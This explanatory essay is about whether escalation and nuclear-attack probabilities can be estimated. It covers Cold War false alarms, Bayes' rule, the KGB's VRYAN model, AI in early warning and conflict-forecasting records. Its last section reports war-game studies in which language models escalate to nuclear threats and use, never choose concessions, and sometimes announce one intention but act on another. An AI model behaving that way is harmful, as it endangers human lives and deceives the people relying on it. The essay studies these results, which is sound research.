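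The Pentagon afterwards required NORAD's commander to determine that the country was under attack before forces went beyond basic precautions. Brown warned Carter to expect more false alerts but assured him that human safeguards left "no chance" of an irretrievable step. That amounts to an estimate of zero, based on a few alarms, all in peacetime. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan objected that officers might have reacted more strongly if relations with Moscow had been worse or if a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm.

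### September 1983: one word on a red screen

Relations were much worse on the night of 26 September 1983, three weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. A siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, recalled staring at a big, back-lit, red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it (quoted in Intel Today, *On This Day*, 2025). The satellites reported one American missile, then four more (Sweeney, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, 2022).

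A computer algorithm had classified the signal as a launch, and once it counted several missiles, the warning became "missile attack". Podvig writes that the alarm went up the chain of command automatically. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. The satellite's sensors also sent operators a visual picture, which did not confirm a launch.

Petrov reported the alarm as false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely even in that tense autumn, and he expected a real one to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, in formal service for only nine months, had given false alarms before. He was not certain. RFE/RL quotes him describing "a funny feeling in my gut". A commission later found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. According to RFE/RL, the satellite had picked up sunlight reflected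 from clouds, and the program meant to filter it out failed.

Every component the crew could test in the equipment check was working, but the report was still wrong. A developer's status light is therefore not enough to show that a tool can be trusted.

Podvig considers the danger of that night somewhat exaggerated. Soviet procedure did not call for a launch based on an alarm alone. At most, the General Staff and political leaders would have issued a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. He finds no evidence that the higher command centres were preparing to treat the alarm as real. Petrov's judgement was sound, but a mistake by him would probably not have started a war.

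Russian doctrine has moved closer to acting on a warning. Since 2020, Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. Podvig thinks the statement may be meant to keep an attacker guessing and that the basic procedures have probably not changed.

### Why reliable data can mean a 1% chance of attack

Even when a very reliable warning system raises an alert, the chance of attack may be small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. The 99% describes how the system performs when there is an attack, and the 99.99% of attack-free days without an alarm describes how it performs when there isn't. Neither figure is the chance that an alert signals a real attack.

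The chance that an alert is real also depends on the prior, which is the chance of an attack that day before anyone sees the alert. If the prior is one in a million, 100 million days would include about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alerts would be real, so the chance of an attack given an alert is about 1%.

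Now suppose a severe crisis has raised the prior to one in 1,000. The same 100 million days would include 100,000 attacks, of which the system would detect 99,000, and it would raise about 9,990 false alarms on the other days. An alert now means about a 91% chance of attack. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is:

chance of attack given an alert = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the share of attacks detected, f is the rate of false alarms on days without an attack, and p is the prior. The sensor is the same in both cases, and the answer goes from 1% to 91% because p changed. The prior comes from a judgement about what the adversary wants and how bad the crisis is, and no sensor measures it. Petrov made that judgement when he decided that a surprise attack was unlikely.

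His other reasons can be included in the same calculation. A warning of a handful of missiles is less likely to be real if only one real attack in 100 would begin that way, while 80% of false alarms look like that. A warning is also less likely to be real if a second, independent sensor is working and also catches 99% of attacks but shows nothing, as the radars did in November 1979.

| What the officer knows | Chance of attack if the prior is 1 in a million | Chance of attack if the prior is 1 in 1,000 |
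|---|---|---|
| The system has raised an alert | 1% | 91% |
| The alert shows only a handful of missiles | 0.01% | 11% |
| A second sensor shows nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

Either clue alone makes a probable attack improbable. The second-sensor row holds only if the two sensors don't fail together, so it would not apply to two screens fed by one computer.

The invented system also gives fewer false alarms than the real one did. NORAD told the Senate investigators that computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year. If each of those errors had counted as an alert, and the system still caught 99% of attacks, an alert in the severe crisis would have meant about a 13% chance of attack instead of 91%.

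Nobody knows whether the prior in a given crisis is one in a million or one in 1,000, and this limits how exact the final figure can be. If both priors are defensible, so is any answer between 1% and 91%. A commander shown only "91%" would not know that the figure assumes the higher prior, which is a judgment about the adversary's intentions. The sensor's two figures are uncertain as well. A false-alarm rate of one day in 10,000 means one false alarm every 27 years on average, so a few years of operation can't confirm it. And since no country has suffered a nuclear missile attack, the 99% detection rate could come only from tests and simulations.

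### VRYAN: a war scare with a percentage

The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, tried to calculate something close to the prior. Its computer model VRYAN (from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack") was meant to warn when the United States had become strong enough to be tempted to strike first. The main source is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, since declassified with some passages removed. The board drew on hundreds of documents and more than 75 interviews, but much of what it knew about the model came second-hand.

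The Soviet Union began using the VRYAN model in 1979. It reportedly held 40,000 weighted items of data, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of the combined power of the United States. Its experts believed the Soviet Union was safe at 60%, though they would have liked 70%. By 1984 the model's estimate was 45%. The experts considered 40% critical. Below that level, the KGB and the military leadership would have told the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security.

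The 45% compared the strength of two countries. Like Indo-Pacific Command's friction score, it was not a probability, and no later event could prove it wrong. Estimating the chance of an American attack from it required assuming that a sufficiently superior United States would be tempted to strike. KGB analysts started from that assumption, so the model could not be used to test it.

Such a figure depends on how its parts are weighted. Suppose a model has only two parts, with Soviet military power at 70% of the American level and the Soviet economy at 20%. With equal weights, the result is 45%. If an analyst counts the economy twice as much as military power, the result falls to about 37%, which is below the critical level, although nothing in either country has changed. VRYAN had 40,000 items to weight, and a war fought mostly without nuclear weapons was a poor guide to weighting them.

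Soviet leaders also had information from outside the model. American politics was public, and from 1981 an intelligence collection programme known as RYAN looked for practical signs that the United States was preparing a surprise attack, according to Fischer's (1997) study of the war scare, published by the CIA. But officers ordered to find signs of an attack tend to report some, so RYAN was a weak check on the model. The board suspected that a computer model particularly appealed to Soviet leaders because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

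It is unclear how far VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders. The model's reports are said to have gone to the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, once a month, but the board found no sign that anyone had tied it to military plans. The leaders' wider fear of war was probably real. American estimates in 1984 stated firmly that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board rejected that judgement as overconfident, and Fischer also thought it was closer to the truth to say the fears were genuine.

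No evidence settled the VRYAN warning as clearly as the lack of radar detections settled the 1979 alarm. During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The American officers in charge did nothing in response. The board thought they were right, but that they had acted on instinct because they had no guidance on what the Soviet alert might mean.

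For later cases, the board wanted analysts to give each major explanation a rough probability, such as "slightly better than even", and to say how dangerous it would be to reject that explanation wrongly. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought Soviet talk of war was probably propaganda. But wrongly acting as if it was propaganda would have been far more dangerous than wrongly acting as if it was sincere, and a single best estimate does not show that difference.

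### AI in nuclear warning

People now debate whether AI would make false alarms rarer or harder to question. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the hope that AI could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can, compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spot a faulty sensor from unusual readings. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would find connections across satellite, radar and intelligence data that analysts might miss.

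Fewer false alarms would be a gain. If AI cut the hypothetical false-alarm rate from one day in 10,000 to one in 100,000, an alert with a prior of one in a million would mean a 9% chance of attack instead of 1%. In the severe crisis, it would mean a 99% chance. The chance of attack would still depend heavily on the prior, and the system would produce a false alarm only about once every 270 years on average.

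Better software might well have filtered out the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm. Matching signatures might not have helped in 1979, when the false data imitated a real attack. A program that compared the display with the sensor data could have caught that error, but the officers caught it themselves within about a minute.

Faster analysis could also give leaders more time to think. Satellites gave about 25 to 30 minutes' warning of a Soviet land-based missile attack, and the officers in 1979 took almost six minutes to determine that the alarm was false. Software that did this in one minute would have given the president nearly five more minutes. That benefit disappears if commanders expect a faster decision because the analysis is faster.

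In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, worries more about false confidence in the information that reaches leaders than about automated launch, which he considers easier to recognise and forbid. He wants the decision to use nuclear weapons to remain human, as Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024. He accepts that AI might improve early warning and so make crises more stable, but thinks the dangers of much faster nuclear decisions, or of less human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits.

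US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, more openly favours speed. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", but that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and accountability. Shanahan cites this as the kind of public commitment to human control that nuclear states should make. Both men want humans to make the decisions, but Shanahan sees the acceleration that Cotton treated as a benefit as a possible source of error.

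Keeping a person in charge doesn't ensure that they can tell when a warning is wrong. In June 1980 officers took random numbers seriously even though their direct sensor data showed no attack. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* describes a hypothetical version of that night with an AI-generated assessment on the screen. A call to NORAD might not help if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion. Automation bias would make matters worse, and Shanahan expects it to be strongest under the time pressure and stress of a crisis.

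Agahi adds that software may detect a launch correctly and still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a threat. CSET proposes a similar division of work, in which AI answers narrow questions that suit it, with measures of confidence attached, and people judge an adversary's intent. In the calculation, software would help with the sensor figures and people would supply the prior.

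That division is hard to maintain if AI also shapes what people believe about intent. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he considered its spread into neighbouring intelligence and planning systems almost certain, and warned that leaders might not know it was shaping their view. For example, a language model might draw on the alert when it summarises the day's intelligence for the officer who has to judge the prior. The officer would then count the alert twice, first when setting the prior and again when updating it. With the invented system and a prior of one in a million, counting the alert once gives a 1% chance of attack, while counting it twice gives 99%.

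Shanahan recommends that American leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear courses of action. The disclosure would also have to list the model's inputs to prevent double counting.

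## Can the probability of escalation be estimated?

Forecasters can estimate the chance of some kinds of escalation, but only roughly. They do best when fighting is already under way and there are many past cases. The panel's 73.4% estimate is for a new clash between two states within 72 hours. Few past cases resemble that, so the evidence will rarely support anything more precise than a broad range.

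### Why a fine estimate may be impossible

Armed conflicts between states are rare, and their frequency changes. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a summary of data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports eight such conflicts in 2025, up from two in 2023 and four in 2024, and the most since its records began in 1946. A base rate calculated from 2025 alone would be four times the rate for 2023, and an average over several decades would mostly reflect years with fewer conflicts.

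Crises also differ from one another, and sorting them by type may reveal little. *Common indicators hurt armed conflict prediction* (2025) grouped conflicts by widely used background indicators and found that the groups did not help to predict how large a conflict would become. This result is about the size of conflicts rather than whether they start, but it gives reason to doubt that crises with the same label, such as "interstate dispute", behave alike.

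An adversary may also be trying to defeat the forecast. Ogîgău-Neamțiu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes decisions under risk, where a staff can estimate probabilities from past records, from decisions under uncertainty, where nobody reliably knows the probabilities or even all the possible outcomes. Equipment failures fall into the first group, but much of war falls into the second because opponents hide their intentions and abandon a pattern once they suspect that someone has learned it. If software has learned that large exercises near a border end peacefully, an adversary can use an exercise to hide preparations for an attack.

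The probability of nuclear escalation is especially hard to estimate. Nuclear weapons were last used in war in 1945, when only one country had them, so forecasters have no examples of a war between nuclear-armed states escalating to a nuclear exchange.

### The reference-class problem

Every crisis belongs to many reference classes, and each class can give a different base rate. Suppose a military staff wants to estimate the chance that a standoff at sea will end in an attack. It counts 300 past military disputes of all kinds. Of these, 40 are broadly similar crises, and 12 of those 40 are standoffs that closely match this one. These numbers are invented.

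| Reference class | Ended in an attack | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close matches | 2 of 12 | 17% | about 5% to 45% |
| Similar crises | 6 of 40 | 15% | about 7% to 29% |
| All disputes | 9 of 300 | 3% | about 2% to 6% |

The ranges are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. If x of n cases escalated, the 95% Wilson interval contains every true rate p for which

|x/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

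In other words, it keeps every rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. The simpler textbook method uses the observed share instead of p under the square root. For 2 cases out of 12, it gives a range from −4% to 38%, which includes impossible negative probabilities.

Using all disputes instead of only the close matches changes the estimate by about 14 percentage points, whereas rounding 16.7% to 17% changes it by a third of a point. If one of the 12 close matches had ended differently, the share that escalated would have been 8% or 25%.

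The narrow range in the last row doesn't make it the best estimate. Of the 260 disputes outside the 40 similar crises, only three ended in an attack, so the large class consists mostly of disputes that were never very dangerous. If the present standoff belongs with the 40, 3% is too low, and adding another thousand minor disputes would only narrow the range around the wrong answer. A Wilson interval allows for luck in a small sample, but not for choosing the wrong class or for a world that has become more violent since the cases occurred.

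The middle row is probably the best starting point, since it includes more cases than the close matches and has nearly the same share. The staff should still show the commander all three rows. They should also choose the classes before counting the outcomes, so that an officer who wants a high estimate can't keep redefining "similar" to get one.

Software has the same problem. A model trained on past crises treats some as more relevant than others through its internal weights, and the commander sees only the result.

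Even when no case in a class escalated, the upper end of the interval is above zero. If 20 comparable nuclear crises had all ended without nuclear use, the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 16%. That record would rule out a very high risk per crisis, but it would be consistent with a risk of either one in ten or one in ten thousand.

### What a decision implies

The main reply to these doubts is that a commander has to act anyway, and any action implies a view of the odds. *Telling the Future's Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that everyone who makes a decision is implicitly forecasting what will happen.

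Suppose the commander has ships in a port within range of the adversary's missiles. The loss from sending them to sea is 1 unit, in fuel and missed maintenance. The loss from leaving them in port is 20 units if an attack comes and zero if it doesn't. Sending them to sea is worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 5%, since 5% of 20 is 1. A commander who leaves them in port is acting as if the chance were below 5%, even if no one has said so.

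With that threshold, the choice of reference class determines the decision, and the decimal place does not affect it. The 17% and 15% estimates both favour going to sea, and the 3% estimate favours staying.

But the commander's choice implies only that the chance is above or below 5%, and it gives no evidence about which. People also act on hunches, and working out the probability a hunch implies doesn't make the hunch well founded. Stating the probability does let other officers challenge it, and recording it lets someone later compare it with what happened. Judging whether the practice produces good estimates requires checking how well people and machines have done at it.

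### What conflict-forecasting systems get right

The best-documented public system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo runs with Uppsala University. It uses machine learning to forecast monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. Most of the conflicts it covers are within countries. Uppsala University counted 65 conflicts involving states in 2025, and only eight were between states. The VIEWS record is therefore only indirectly relevant to a standoff between two navies.

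PRIO reports that VIEWS correctly predicted six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. That is useful to an aid agency deciding where to send supplies. But wars tend to continue, so to judge the skill of these forecasts, a reader would also need to know how many of each year's ten deadliest countries had been in the top ten the year before.

More formal tests show clear skill at ranking places by danger. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) reports scores for the 2020 version of VIEWS on a map of Africa divided into squares about 55 kilometres across. For violence involving a state, VIEWS had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.921. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with violence than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a forecast that next month will look like the last known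 month scored 0.62.

The Brier score for the same forecasts was 0.0046, which is low mainly because violence was rare. It occurred in only about 0.5% of the cases, so answering "0.5%" every time would have scored about 0.0050. Von der Maase's own model, HydraNet, did better than VIEWS on the study's main measure of ranking but had a Brier score of 0.009, worse than answering zero everywhere. A model can therefore be good at finding the dangerous places and still give poor probabilities for them. HydraNet's forecasts of state violence also got worse over the 36 months they covered. Their score on the main ranking measure fell from about 0.6 to below 0.25, and their Brier score worsened sharply after the first year, though their AUC declined only gradually.

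New conflicts are much harder to forecast than continuing ones. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, studied outbreaks of deadly violence in more than 190 countries. Just after a conflict ends, the chance that it restarts the next month is close to 40%. After ten peaceful years, the monthly chance of an outbreak is about 0.2%. They trained one model using only the time since earlier violence, and tested it on months after the training period.

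| Model | AUC, all outbreaks | AUC, after ten peaceful years |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict history only | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News text only | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The history model's score of 0.92 came almost entirely from countries that had recently been at war. In countries with ten years of peace, it did no better than chance. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.92 to a commander who needs a forecast for a country that has been at peace for a decade.

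News coverage helped predict the hard cases. Mueller and Rauh reduced more than four million articles to 30 topics and found that coverage of terrorism rose before outbreaks while coverage of trade and the economy fell. But when the base rate is 0.2%, a warning from a model with an AUC of 0.79 doesn't make an outbreak likely. A model of about that quality might catch half of all outbreaks while raising false alarms in 13% of the months without one. By Bayes' rule, which also applies to missile warnings, a country it flagged would have a 0.8% chance of an outbreak the next month. That is low, but it is nearly four times the base rate and could justify sending a diplomat.

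Forecasting changes in violence has also proved difficult. In 2020 the VIEWS team ran a contest to predict changes in the number of deaths in African conflicts. *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) concluded that the models had some predictive power months ahead, and that combining them worked significantly better than the average single entry. But *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reported that, on common measures, a model that always predicted "no change" beat most of the entries in the same contest, and that even sophisticated models failed to predict outbreaks in peaceful places.

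Entrants in a second contest had to forecast a full distribution of possible death tolls instead of one number. Hegre and colleagues explain that one number can hide the danger. An expected toll of 1.2 deaths could describe a district where one or two people will almost certainly die, or one with a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120. The VIEWS forecast for Ukraine has the same problem on a larger scale. PRIO gives an average of 28,300 battle deaths for 2026, from a model that allows for the possibility that the war ends. The average would be the same if the war were equally likely to stop at once or to kill 56,600 people.

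In February 2025, partway through the second contest, PRIO reported that the leading entry was a benchmark called Conflictology, which treats the death tolls of the past 12 months as the range of what might happen next. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, say that their more complex models ultimately ranked first among the contributions for small areas. Their margins were thin. In their tests on 2022, the main model's error score was 1.127, against 1.138 for predicting no deaths anywhere. They argue from simulated data that such small gaps reflect real improvement, since almost every square on the map is peaceful and easy to get right. But they also found that their models, like others, predict where violence will occur better than when. For one part of Cameroon where many people died, the model had put the chance of any deaths below 1%.

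Estimation is difficult partly because these systems rely heavily on recent violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which presents a rival model, compares forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023. The VIEWS map looked like a blurred copy of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only seven squares reached that level. This single example was chosen to show the rival model's strengths, but the pattern agrees with what Mueller and Rauh found.

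The published systems are weakest at predicting when escalation will happen and at predicting it in cases with no recent fighting to extrapolate from. A commander with a 72-hour window needs both kinds of prediction.

### Human and AI forecasters

People can also forecast political events with measurable skill. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which the US government began in 2010. Teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining probability judgements about world events. The most accurate forecasters in such contests became known as superforecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what wouldn't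 as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Until recently, AI systems forecast less accurately than superforecasters. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports 2024 results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about real events. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when given the human crowd's forecast.

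Two studies from late 2025 reported different levels of AI forecasting performance, but their results aren't directly comparable. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench questions. A month later, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reported a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 prediction-market questions, not much better than answering 50% every time. The studies used different questions, and Brier scores depend on how easy the questions are. The second study also gave a general-purpose model one standard prompt, while the first tested a system built for forecasting.

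The gap between AI and human forecasters then closed faster than Metaculus, a forecasting platform, had expected. In February 2026 it said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027 (Metaculus, 2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

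These results are serious evidence that machines can forecast politics, but weaker evidence that they can forecast military crises. "Parity" here means that the test found no statistically clear difference, and a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. *Telling the Future* compares the tournament results to exhibition matches, a notable concession because its author works with one of the competing companies.

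Recent questions for AI forecasters asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, who had won seats in an Ethiopian election, and where the Pope would travel. An AI system can answer such questions well by reading more than a person could, including election results in Amharic and Vatican newsletters. During a standoff, however, the most important documents are secret, and some public ones may be deceptive. AI forecasters may still help a military staff assess public information. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, one of the companies developing them, has worked for the British government.

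Commanders also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of attack if the fleet sails closer and the chance if it holds position. *Astral Codex Ten's The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind superforecasters on conditional questions, though they were waiting for a better test.

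Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a plan. Commanders may sail closer more often when the intelligence is already alarming. Crises in which fleets sail closer would then end in attacks more often, even if the move had no effect. A forecaster could correctly give a 40% chance of attack if the fleet sails closer and 15% if it doesn't, and a commander could wrongly conclude that holding position would reduce the risk from 40% to 15%.

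A fair test of a language model's escalation estimates uses events that haven't happened yet, because the model's training data probably includes how past crises ended. A developer who shows that a tool performs well on past crises has therefore given only weak evidence that it works. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes this leakage of outcomes into training data as a persistent problem in tests of geopolitical forecasting. It also cites work showing that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know an outcome fails to reproduce real ignorance.

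Nuclear use is too rare for anyone to check enough forecasts of it against outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in forecasting the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, which has no precedent. It recommends scoring forecasters on intermediate questions whose answers become known. In a nuclear crisis, these could include whether a state will raise its alert level or recall its ambassador by Friday. A good record on such questions would be a reason to listen to a forecaster, but it wouldn't establish how often an alert leads to nuclear use.

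### When a warning changes the outcome

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of attack can affect what it predicts. Dennis Phua describes how this happens in *AI and Military Decision-Making*, a commentary published in June 2026 by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. A warning arrives before anyone understands what it means. Leaders take precautions because doing nothing seems riskier, and the other side sees those precautions. Ships that leave port for safety may look like they are preparing to strike, extra surveillance may look like a search for targets, and talks with allies may look like the forming of a coalition.

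Phua's example is China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise around Taiwan in May 2024, shortly after President Lai Ching-te took office. Governments could read it as a political signal, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war, and they had to decide how to respond while all of these readings were plausible. AI did not cause that problem, but Phua worries that faster warning may leave less time to test the readings before someone takes visible action.

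Software could tighten the feedback loop between a commander's actions and an adversary's. Suppose a tool estimates a 15% chance of attack, and the commander sends the ships to sea. The adversary sees them leave and moves its missiles out of barracks. The tool detects the missiles and raises its estimate to 30%. Each step is reasonable, and the second estimate may be correct, but part of the increase results from the commander's response to the first.

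Precautions can also prevent the attack. The tool's record will then show a false alarm, even though the warning may have worked. If the precautions instead provoke an attack, the record will show a correct warning. In both cases, the record is a poor guide to how good the original estimate was, and developers who retrain the software on such records will build these errors into it. To reduce this problem, each estimate should include the friendly action it assumes, and staff should record what their own side did after every warning.

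Phua suggests asking four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning: whether others will see the response, whether it can be reversed, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. Phua accepts that delay is sometimes the greater danger. The commentary offers an argument and historical examples but doesn't measure how often precautions make a crisis worse. A commander therefore can't use it to work out how much to adjust a 15% estimate, though the four questions apply whatever the true figure is.

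### When no single probability is defensible

A staff that can't justify a forecast can still prepare scenarios. A forecast states how likely an event is, while a scenario describes one way events could unfold without estimating its likelihood. Counting how often simulated crises end in war isn't enough to establish that likelihood. Scenarios help planners notice dangers they had overlooked, but a detailed story can seem likelier than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely. For example, an attack on the port after a drone collision can't be more probable than an attack on the port for any reason.

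Imprecise probability uses a range in the decision. The staff considers every value from 3% to 17%, rather than choosing among 3%, 15% and 17%, and asks whether the same plan is best for all of them. If an attack would cause a loss of 200 units, going to sea is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 0.5%, so it is the better plan throughout the range. If the loss would be 4 units, the threshold is 25%, so staying is better throughout. With the original loss of 20 units, the threshold is 5%, which lies inside the range, so the method does not determine which plan is better.

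The range alone doesn't show whether to go to sea. Friedman and Zeckhauser would have the staff condense it into one number, and giving the three classes equal weight produces about 12%, which favours going. This is reasonable if the staff can defend the weights. If it can't, the 12% looks like a finding but rests on an arbitrary choice.

Researchers at RAND have developed methods for what they call deep uncertainty, in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how the situation works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. One of these methods, robust decision making, starts with the plans instead of a forecast. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, and use what they learn to design a plan that does acceptably well in most of them.

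Suppose a third plan in the port example keeps crews aboard and engines warm so that most ships could leave on short notice. It costs 0.2 units and would cut the loss in an attack from 20 units to 5.

| Plan | Expected cost if the chance of attack is 3% | Expected cost if it is 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the ships in port | 0.60 | 3.40 |
| Send them to sea | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Keep them ready to sail | 0.35 | 1.05 |

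Keeping the ships ready is the best of the three plans when the chance of attack is between about 1% and 16%, so it is the best at 3% and almost the best at 17%. The staff therefore only has to judge whether the probability is clearly above 16%, which is easier than estimating it, though the 12 close matches alone would not rule out a probability that high. The plan is also easier to reverse than sending the ships to sea and may be harder for the adversary to see, so it does better on Phua's questions.

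This approach takes time and staff, and a commander with 72 hours may have little of either. Fast software could help by testing more futures. The approach can also lead to a plan that does somewhat worse in the most likely case in order to avoid disaster in others. Its results depend on which plans and futures the analysts thought to include. If the adversary cuts the port's fuel supply instead of firing missiles, the commander will find no guidance in the table. Someone also still has to decide which futures are too unlikely to plan for, which requires a rough judgement of probability.

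## What does a percentage from a simulated crisis measure?

A percentage from a simulated crisis is usually the share of runs in which an AI model took a given action, such as launching a nuclear weapon. It describes how that model behaves in that scenario under the simulation's rules. It should not be read as the chance of a real event unless someone has shown that such percentages match what happens in real crises.

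An AI-only war game can run hundreds of times in a few hours, and planning projects such as Thunderforge aim to include AI war-gaming. If 734 of 1,000 runs ended in an attack, a developer could put 73.4% on the invented panel. The figure would be accurate to the decimal place as a share of the runs, but a commander would probably take it for the chance of a real attack.

### How a war game produces a number

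Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues built an influential early simulation in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes how copies of one language model played eight countries, each with its own history and goals. Scenarios opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident. On each of 14 simulated days, every country picked from 27 permitted actions, and a language model summarised the results for the next day. The researchers scored each action, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran each simulation ten times. A researcher can get a percentage from a game like this by picking a threshold and calculating the share of runs that crossed it.

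All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated early on, with no predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared language models with national security experts in a US–China crisis game that had no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison gives a human baseline, but experts in a game don't face the consequences that leaders face in a crisis.

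### Payne's 21 games

The most widely quoted percentage comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models received a description of each action but not the score Payne had assigned to it. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5% to 15% risk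 of an accident that pushed the action one to three steps higher.

At least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76%. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less severe choices. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or withdrawal.

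The 95% figure depends on how Payne coded the actions. His threshold for tactical use includes every action above it on the scale, including a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, neither of which involves firing a weapon. He notes three occasions when a model made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The share of games with a nuclear strike may therefore be lower than 95%.

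The 95% figure also depends on counting games instead of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which sounds like a share of decisions. Payne lists 28 decisions at or above the tactical nuclear threshold, a count that leaves out the last turn of each game. Even if both sides had crossed the threshold on every last turn, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all decisions.

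A choice that models rarely make can still appear in many long games. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of its decisions, independently each time, a game with 31 decisions (about the average in Payne's tournament) would have a 47% chance of including nuclear use at least once. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose nuclear use in under 2% of their answers to escalation questions. That figure is a share of single answers, not whole games, so it doesn't contradict Payne's 95%.

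Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour sharply. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six open-ended plays (17%) and in all eight of its plays with a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight deadline games. Its overall rate of 64% is far from the rate in either condition and depends on how many plays had a deadline. With ten open-ended plays and four deadline plays, the same behaviour would have given about 40%.

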